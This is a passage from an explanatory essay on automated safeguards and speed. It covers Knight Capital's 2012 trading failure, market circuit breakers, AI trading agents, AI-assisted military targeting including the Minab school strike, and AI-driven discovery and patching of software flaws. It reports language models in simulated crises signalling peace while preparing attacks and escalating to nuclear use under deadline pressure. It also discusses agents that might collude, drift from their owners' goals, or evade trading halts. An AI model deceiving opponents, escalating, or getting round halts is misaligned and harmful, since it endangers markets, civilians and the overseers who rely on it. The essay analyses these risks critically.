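Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed a new version on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. The new version reused the setting that had turned on the old function. Orders that worked properly on seven servers therefore activated the old function on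 the eighth, and it kept sending orders without stopping.

The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight's computers began sending staff emails that named the obsolete function. They sent 97 before the opening. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. They couldn't tell where it came from, because the account collected leftover positions from several systems. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

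In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it mostly didn't own. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute the program ran. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, and Knight merged with a competitor the following year.

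Staff took about two and a quarter hours to respond, counting from the first email, and for most of that time no damage had occurred. They missed the warning, then couldn't make sense of what they saw. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such instructions would have let them act without first understanding the problem.

Knight had even set a limit of $2 million on the account where the shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second:

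($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second

At that pace, an automatic halt set at $2 million would have triggered within the first second. Such a tight limit might have interrupted legitimate business, but a $200 million limit would still have triggered in under a minute and a half. The firm knew how to build an automatic halt, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit.

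In November 2010, the SEC had also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that keep orders from exceeding preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its systems and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Without working controls in Knight's systems, the rule could not stop the program once it was running. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million more than fourteen months after the losses, in its first case under the rule.

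### Why a slow rule can act quickly, and where it fails

If people set the rule for a halt in advance, a computer only has to observe the market and act during the emergency, and it can do both in a fraction of a second. CME's staff could take as long as they liked to choose the 6-point threshold and the five-second pause. But a computer following the rule can't consider anything its designers left out, so it will sometimes stop a market that was working properly.

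How much this matters depends on what a pause costs. Suppose a needless pause costs $1 million and a pause during a real crash saves $100 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real crash is above about 1 per cent (1 ÷ 101), even though most pauses at that threshold will be false alarms. If a needless pause costs $50 million, the chance has to be above a third. Five seconds without E-mini trading costs little, so a sensitive trigger makes sense there. The same trigger would be a bad idea for a system that people can't safely interrupt, such as an aircraft's flight controls.

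Automatic halts can make prices less reliable when many happen at once, even if each halt follows its rule. This happened on 24 August 2015, when a steep fall at the opening was followed by 1,278 limit up-limit down halts in 471 securities, according to SEC staff. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. Traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares weren't trading, and they couldn't correct its price while the fund itself was halted.

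A threshold can also fit the previous crisis too closely. The trading halts introduced in the US stock market after the 1987 crash did not take effect during the flash crash. They required the Dow Jones index to fall by at least 10 per cent, and after 2:30 p.m. a 10 per cent fall no longer triggered one. At its lowest, around 2:47, the Dow was down about 9 per cent. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent, and the revised halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Knight had made the same mistake on a small scale after October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its systems traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders too.

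Investors can sometimes tell that a trading halt is approaching. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market reached both levels within half an hour of opening. Investors who expected a closure had good reason to sell while they still could, and their selling brought the closure nearer. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

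Trading can also move to wherever the halt doesn't apply. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on, often with very few buyers. The SEC therefore made the new halts cover every exchange. Even so, an error like Knight's needs a limit inside the firm. A halt triggered by price moves would have been a poor defence against that fault, because only 37 of the 154 stocks affected moved by more than 10 per cent.

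### Trading by AI agents

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 were far simpler than AI agents, but a halt triggered by price applies to both. Today's agents are also not the fastest traders. The ones that Tang and colleagues timed on games took about three seconds or more per action, so the E-mini's half-second plunge would have ended before they could act. Knight's engineers couldn't find an error in their own conventional code in 45 minutes, so engineers are unlikely to work out quickly why an agent is making bad trades. It is safer to disconnect the agent and investigate afterwards.

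Regulators worry more about many agents doing the same thing. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* that agents that react alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from those their owners set. Kirilenko and colleagues' findings make this more plausible, since programs trading as they usually did took part in the worst minutes of the flash crash.

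Agents might also weaken halts in a way older programs couldn't. The fund's selling program did not account for CME's safeguard. An agent that can read the exchange's rules could sell just before a threshold is reached, much as Chinese investors rushed to sell before trading halted in 2016. It could also switch to a market without halts. This is a reason to make halts cover all connected markets and to test them with agents that can read the rules.

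Exchanges have advantages that few other users of AI share. They can detect trouble from price movements, every order passes through their computers, and they can cancel some trades afterwards. An automatic shutdown for agents that work with files, emails and websites would need a different trigger, and those agents' actions may be harder to undo.

The Bank of England's public warnings grew stronger between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By 12 November, Hall was warning that AI trading agents might collude,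 make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

In her speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an AI agent does. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

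These are still questions and experiments, and the danger may not be close. Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought that could change quickly. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said they expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue. They have an interest in believing that, but if they are right, regulators have time to test new thresholds before agents trade on a large scale. In 2010, regulators chose the thresholds for individual shares only after the crash.

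## Choosing targets and managing crises in war

Stock exchanges can cancel some trades hours after a malfunction, but the harm from a missile strike is irreversible, so any human check has to come before the launch. Armed forces now use software that proposes targets much faster than their staff used to find them, and they have to decide how much of the time saved to use for checking those targets.

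### From sensor data to a strike order

The US military's main targeting program is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage with AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how an operator uses it.

The program first collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models search live video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. The operator picks a target, and the program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking into account distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator then chooses a weapon, orders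 the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. Language models, which Palantir added later, answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what to do next.

AI saves time mostly by speeding up information gathering. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, removing the collection work would make the whole job about 33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.03) without reducing the time spent on analysis. Faster targeting therefore doesn't require hastier judgement, though commanders can also use the saved time to approve more targets.

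### Reported speeds and staff numbers

The best-known figure for staff comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). In exercises, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises ended with soldiers firing live rounds at practice targets, so the comparison doesn't show how 20 people would cope with a real enemy or a city full of civilians.

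Army leaders also wanted to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike it. That would allow 3.6 seconds per decision if one commander made them all, or 72 seconds if twenty people shared the work equally. In 2024, an officer told C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, that one pass through the targeting process took less than a minute. None of these numbers measures how long people spent on approvals in a real war, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published one that does.

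Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, from a White House count, that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. The first day's total probably reflects planning as much as speed, because air campaigns usually open with targets that staff selected beforehand.

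Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. If so, it could process almost 15 times as many targets as US forces hit on an average day in Iran. In that case, the bottleneck must have moved from finding targets to checking them, approving them or getting weapons to them.

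In July 2026, CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, described a decades-old 72-hour timetable that is still used for deliberate planning of each day's air missions. CSET thinks AI could shorten the timetable. The main obstacle is access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

People disagree about how much human review remains. Global Security Review rejects the idea that officers approve strikes in seconds, and says analysts still verify the intelligence and lawyers still review it. Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Both accounts may be accurate, because an organisation can keep every step of a review while leaving too little time to do it properly.

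### Results in Iran and the school in Minab

American officials say that fast targeting kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. That is plausible, since Maven can read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. But target counts include mistakes, and they don't show that the campaign achieved its aims any sooner.

On the first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military compound next door. Preliminary findings indicate that the targeting data were about nine years out of date, according to *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary by Burak Oktenli for the British defence institute RUSI.

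Sources differ on how much AI was to blame. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that the cause was probably human error, and sources gave the same explanation in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review's investigators found that old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The summary's headline overstates these findings, which list AI as one of several causes.

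Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts telling staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Like Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which could not stop an order, the alerts could not stop a target from being passed on. If the software had blocked each target until someone confirmed the data, the alerts would have worked as an automatic halt.

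Rechecking would also have risked little, because a school can't move while analysts look at newer pictures. Satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. The Pentagon had a programme for this kind of work, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

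The military responded to the mistake far more slowly than it chose targets. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. According to Egypt Independent, signs that outdated intelligence was partly responsible emerged after about a week, and investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April. More than 120 days after the strike, the government had not formally released any findings. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that by September, CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence.

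At the campaign's average pace, US forces hit about 2,400 targets in a week. Any other strikes based on equally old data could have gone ahead before anyone understood what had happened in Minab. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public explanation after grave harm to civilians. Stopping a whole campaign would seriously disrupt military operations, and an enemy could exploit the pause. A narrower rule could suspend only strikes that depend on data older than a set limit, and it could take effect before investigators decide who was at fault.

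Longer experience with Maven doesn't show that it makes strikes more accurate either. According to Tech Brew, as of 2024 it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in US military tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its models have improved since. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's algorithms reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where the US military introduced them in December 2017. The number of strikes that used the algorithms is still secret, so the analysis can't separate their effect from that of other changes in the war.

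### RAND's 2020 wargame

The mistake in Minab involved one side's machines. When both sides automate, their machines may also trigger reactions from each other. Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored this with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In a wargame, people play the leaders of opposing sides and respond to each other's moves. The researchers set theirs in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, as Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game also involved the United States, Japan and South Korea.

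Players could choose how much their machines did without human approval, and they used this choice to signal to the other side. Putting a weapon on a more autonomous setting showed resolve, presumably because the other side would then expect a response even if people hesitated. But the same setting removes the chance to hesitate when hesitation would help. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that no player had intended.

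The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A commander who sees an enemy ship turn away may take it as an offer to back off. A program that tracks only whether the ship is in range could miss the offer. Crewed ships and aircraft seemed better at deterring an opponent than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

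RAND calls the study exploratory. The game showed one way speed could turn a crisis into a wider conflict, but it can't show how likely that is. The players were also guessing how future weapons would behave.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the national leaders on both sides of simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. All three were quick to cross the nuclear threshold.

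The most important result for the question of speed is that one model seemed passive when a game had no fixed end, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose by a deadline. Testing a model without time pressure may therefore reveal little about the advice it would give in an emergency. Generals and presidents also behave differently under pressure, but a government can at least study how its own leaders have acted before.

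Other results depend on the set-up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and tests whether the language of the prompt affects a model's restraint. It also describes a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts a US–China crisis scenario. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models considerably. By contrast, the AI players avoided war in a game that League and Dawson described in the defence publication War on the Rocks in September 2026. Nobody yet knows what makes a model escalate in one game and hold back in another.

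League and Dawson want researchers to design such games as experiments, changing one condition at a time and playing often enough to rule out chance. This is much easier with language models, because a researcher can run the same crisis a thousand times overnight. Researchers can also do it with people on a smaller scale. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* drew on crisis games that the institute ran in 2023 as a randomised trial with experienced players.

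Even a thousand runs would show only how a particular model responds to particular instructions. Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargames produce human data, and that much of their value lies in how and why players reach a decision. A language model's stated reasons are poor evidence of how a president would think, and neither human players nor models face real destruction in a game. These games can expose a dangerous tendency in a model before a government relies on its advice. They can't estimate the chance of a nuclear war, because that also depends on who asks the model, what else they know and whether they follow its recommendations.

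### Deciding before the fight

The argument for delegating decisions to machines is that if two forces are otherwise equal and only one waits for human approval, the other shoots first. Aegis, a naval air-defence system, and Israel's Iron Dome fire at incoming missiles automatically because the missiles would arrive before people could discuss a response. Fortune (2026) reports that drones must also act without human guidance when an enemy jams their radio signals. According to Hvylya, Brigadier General John Cogbill of CENTCOM said that shortening "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, is "universally good".

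The word "universally" is hard to defend after Minab. A force that waits to respond to an incoming missile will be hit, but it usually loses little by waiting an hour to strike a building that has stood in the same place for years. The argument for delegation is therefore strong for defence and for fighting under jamming, but weak for most fixed targets. Surprise is a partial exception because a force may want to hit hundreds of buildings at the same moment, though it can still check them all the week before.

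White (2026), the deputy director of a strategy centre at the US Army War College, accepts that armies face real pressure to go faster but worries about the consequences. He thinks Boyd's loop is turning into a linear process he calls "predict-act". A program forecasts what the enemy will do, gives the forecast a confidence score, and acts if the score is above a preset level. A person sets the conditions under which the machine will fire but no longer decides whether to fire.

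An enemy who understands this can feed false signals to the sensors and provoke a reaction that suits him. A forecast based on past wars may also miss something new. White's greatest fear is that two nuclear-armed states will both have such systems. A faulty sensor could trigger one side's response, which would trigger the other's, and the two would be at war within seconds, before any leader had noticed.

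He compares this to the flash crash, which he blames on high-frequency trading programs. The trading records Kirilenko and colleagues studied don't support blaming those programs alone, but the comparison is still useful because a single exchange could pause everyone's trading for five seconds during the crash, while no institution can pause two armies. Each army therefore has to build restraint into its own machines and hope the other does too.

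White wants commanders to set those restraints before a fight begins. They would demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less certainty when defending against a fast attack. When a system's confidence is low, it should automatically wait or take a defensive position. Separate teams would try to fool the army's own AI, and staff would have to reconstruct a machine's plan by hand at random times so that they didn't forget how.

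The confidence threshold is the weakest of these safeguards. A program that is right 99 per cent of the time when it reports 99 per cent confidence would still make ten mistakes a day at 1,000 targets a day. Deception is worse, because a good fake raises the program's confidence and so passes the threshold more easily. Waiting by default and trying to fool one's own system are more promising, since neither relies on the program's estimate of its own accuracy.

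Oktenli also wants people to make the important decisions early. His model is Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on two sites in about 25 minutes, but planners had spent years matching the weapons to the targets. The crews carried out decisions that others had already made and tested. He argues that in Epic Fury, speed removed the time when somebody would have checked whether the data were current.

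He concedes that a few closely watched nuclear sites were an easier problem, and that no military can script every operation. Decisions made in advance can also become outdated, as in Minab, where somebody had classified the building as military years earlier and nobody had checked again. Deciding early helps only if the decision stops applying when the facts change. Oktenli's demand for a fixed point at which someone validates the data would meet this objection if the check happens close enough to the strike.

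A country that contributes to a NATO operation can use a "red card" to refuse to take part in a strike that breaks its national rules. Its officer first needs to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If the whole process takes seconds, the officer has no time to check them, and the country cannot use its right to object.

Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions, but in 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

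### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have gone furthest in promising human control over nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep people in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement.

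These are political promises without inspections. The American and Chinese one is narrower, covering the decision itself but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. A president who has six minutes to respond to an AI system's report of an attack is formally in control, but that control is real only if someone can check the report in that time.

Writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a state's willingness to accept that delay depends heavily on its second-strike forces, the weapons it could still use after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for confirmation, because it could still retaliate afterward. One that fears losing these forces in a first strike has a reason to automate its response. Horowitz therefore expects states with more confidence in their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI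 in ways that cause escalation at machine speed.

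## Finding, attacking and repairing software flaws

A missile does its damage at once, but a mistake in a program can sit there harmlessly for years until somebody finds it. Security researchers call the mistake a vulnerability, or flaw, if it lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never allowed. Once a defender has found one, the software's maker has to write a repair, or patch, and every user has to install it. Attackers only have to learn how to use the flaw before some of those users have finished. A user is safe if

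time to write the repair + time to install it < time until attackers use the flaw

counting from the day somebody first finds it. AI has greatly sped up the finding. It has helped some makers write repairs faster too, but there is little sign that users install them any sooner.

### The surge in discoveries

By 13 November 2026, the public catalogue of known flaws had gained 100,222 entries since January, according to a count by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, also gives a second count of 97,664 as of the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. Some of the growth, however, comes from a change in record-keeping, because more organisations are now allowed to add entries to the catalogue, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of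 flaws and attacks.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

Anthropic's own search for flaws is the easiest for outsiders to follow. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to the company's Mythos model to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and publishes a running count of the results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

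The May figures below come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
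| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Anthropic's models produced candidate flaws about 28 times as fast as the maintainers of open-source programs produced repairs, though many of the candidates may be worthless. The middle row understates how many messages maintainers received, because the November total of reports leaves out duplicates that Anthropic had counted earlier.

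Human review of the findings was the first bottleneck. Six outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November, and Anthropic says this review determines how fast the whole project moves. In October it began offering unchecked findings to maintainers who wanted them, which reduces the load on Anthropic's reviewers but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 that were public, he decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he had yet to assess the other nine.

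The review firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they examined. The two results are compatible because the firms also counted duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix as confirmed. One project is too small a sample to judge the quality of unchecked findings in general, but its maintainers had to spend time on the bad ones.

### How many of the reported flaws have a repair

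Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. By these figures, maintainers have fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. VulnCheck prefers to compare the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6 per cent, but this is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

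The dashboard's figure of 629 repairs works out at 12 per cent. Anthropic doesn't explain why its ledger marks only 217 as repaired. Its policy has been to wait 45 days after a repair before publishing full details, so the ledger may be behind, but that is a guess. In June, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the tiny number of patches weird and complained that Anthropic was withholding details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Whichever figure is right, most of the reported flaws are still unrepaired.

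Together with the May figures, the two counts suggest a minimum for the typical repair time, though neither gives an average. Even if all 629 repairs went to the 1,596 flaws that maintainers knew about on 22 May, which is very unlikely, only 39 per cent of those flaws had a repair 164 days later. Some of the 1,596 may since have turned out to be duplicates, which would raise the share. The typical repair still seems to take more than five months, while the usual allowance before publication has been 90 days. The ledger began in 2026, so it can't show whether maintainers were quicker in 2024.

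### Why repairing takes longer than finding

A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem, change the code, and check that the change doesn't break other programs that rely on it. Many maintainers are volunteers who do this in their spare time, so they can handle only slightly more reports when more arrive. By November they had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so most of the delay comes after someone has read the report.

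Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it have done much better. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in a single day (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Its record for a whole year before 2026 was 1,261. Another 1,093 fixes in November took the year's total past 5,100 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Defenders are therefore using AI too, and slow repair is largely due to a lack of staff.

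Spending more money can't speed up every repair. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes an exception to its timelines for critical infrastructure, where updates are hard to deploy, and for flaws in a shared technical specification, which many vendors have to change together. An extreme case would be a weakness in an encryption standard, which people worried about after Anthropic's lattice cryptography results in November.

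For most other flaws, Anthropic is giving software makers less time before it publishes details. From January 2027, it will wait 30 days after reporting a serious flaw, instead of 90, and 45 days for others. Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it private for three months no longer protects anyone. It will still send a suggested repair where it can, and agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports.

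Publishing a flaw's details after 30 days is a gamble that maintainers will speed up. If a volunteer still needs five months, attackers get the details four months before the repair exists. If attackers would have found the flaw anyway, publication at least warns users, who can switch off the affected feature. Which of these happens more often depends on how often flaws are rediscovered, and Anthropic says only that it is seeing more rediscovery.

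### Installing the repair

A repair does nothing until users install it, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the repairs it counts. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report estimated that organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, once a patch was available. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the rating agency Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. The two firms probably measured different things, so the longer time may not reflect a slowdown, but it certainly doesn't show the kind of improvement that Microsoft has made in writing repairs.

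Delay in installing updates is partly a sensible precaution. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, which is quick by most standards, but staff had to restore many of the machines by hand and airlines cancelled flights for days. After an incident like this, a hospital has good reason to test updates on a few computers first. Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, including that defence requires reliability and involves more bureaucracy. An administrator may lose her job if an update crashes the payroll system, whereas attackers can try again when a tool fails.

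Large batches of repairs take more work to test because more changes mean more chances for something to break. Testing 1,400 repairs isn't fourteen times the work of testing 100, though, because Microsoft bundles many of its Windows repairs together. Security experts told Krebs that the big releases were straining corporate security teams.

### How soon attackers arrive

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, found that for flaws first exploited in 2023, attacks began an average of five days after the patch came out, down from 32 days for 2021 and 2022. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical-records program, in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were using five newly published flaws against the decoys within 24 hours of the flaws entering the public catalogue.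 The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days, from only 12 internet addresses.

That is one program, and VulnCheck chose to write about it because it was alarming. Still, a clinic that took three months to install the repairs would have been exposed for nearly all of that time. Google's analysts have a plausible explanation for the speed. They told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and public announcements than to have it look for unknown flaws. Publishing a repair may therefore endanger users who don't install it quickly.

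Some warnings about speed use far smaller numbers. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites 27 seconds from CrowdStrike and 22 seconds from Mandiant, and concludes that no process in which a person reads an alert and then withdraws access can work. Both numbers measure what happens after a break-in, rather than how quickly attackers learn to use a flaw. CrowdStrike's, from its 2026 Global Threat Report, is the fastest case it saw of an intruder moving from one computer to another on the same network. The average was 29 minutes, down from 48 in 2024. Mandiant's, from M-Trends 2026, is the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group getting access. That median was more than eight hours in 2022, and it seems more likely that gangs automated the handover than that they became a thousand times faster at hacking.

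Both firms sell defences, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the most alarming figure. Even their averages are worrying, because few companies can get an engineer to understand an alert and act on it within 29 minutes at three in the morning. But an intruder who has reached a second computer hasn't necessarily stolen or destroyed anything yet, so irreversible harm usually takes longer than 29 minutes. A company can also let software cut a suspicious computer off from the network and leave the investigation until morning. Like an automatic halt on a stock exchange, this can be triggered by a false alarm. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose something similar for AI systems, a gateway that would allow, alter or block each action in under a tenth of a second, but they haven't tested it.

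### Whether a steady 1.4 per cent is good news

Attackers never touch most flaws. According to VulnCheck, the share they exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent while the total has more than doubled. Taken at face value, that gives

2025: 0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670 exploited flaws

2026, to mid-November: 0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

If attackers use a steady share of new software flaws, doubling the flaws doubles the attacks. For example, a security team that can handle 20 emergencies a year can keep up when its software has 1,000 new flaws and attackers use 14 of them. If the number of flaws doubles to 2,000, the team faces 28 emergencies and misses eight.

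The real increase may be smaller. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because changes in who can add entries affect one count and not the other. Google avoids this problem by counting exploited flaws directly. It found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Google's criteria are evidently much stricter than VulnCheck's, but both sets of figures show an increase.

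Late entries have the opposite effect. Attackers have had little time to use a flaw published in November, and official lists can miss attacks that are already happening. On 4 December, nearly four weeks after the first attacks, none of the OpenEMR flaws was in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

Flaws that AI finds don't seem especially useful to attackers so far. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was helping research more than attack. This is mildly encouraging, although Anthropic keeps the details of most of its findings private, so attackers can't easily use them. Attackers also have junk to sort through. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes reviewing thousands of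 supposed attack programs posted online. The most common reason for rejecting one was that it contained no attack code.

The doubled total also partly reflects defenders' success. Most of these flaws existed before AI found them, and each one that a maker repairs is one fewer for attackers to discover later, once users install the repair. If attackers ignore more than 98 per cent of flaws, a team also doesn't have to install every repair at once. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends setting priorities by evidence of attacks, how exposed a machine is and what its failure would cost the business. That is good advice for a team with too little time, but OpenEMR's absence from CISA's list suggests that evidence of attacks can come too late to be the only guide.

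### Where attackers are slow too

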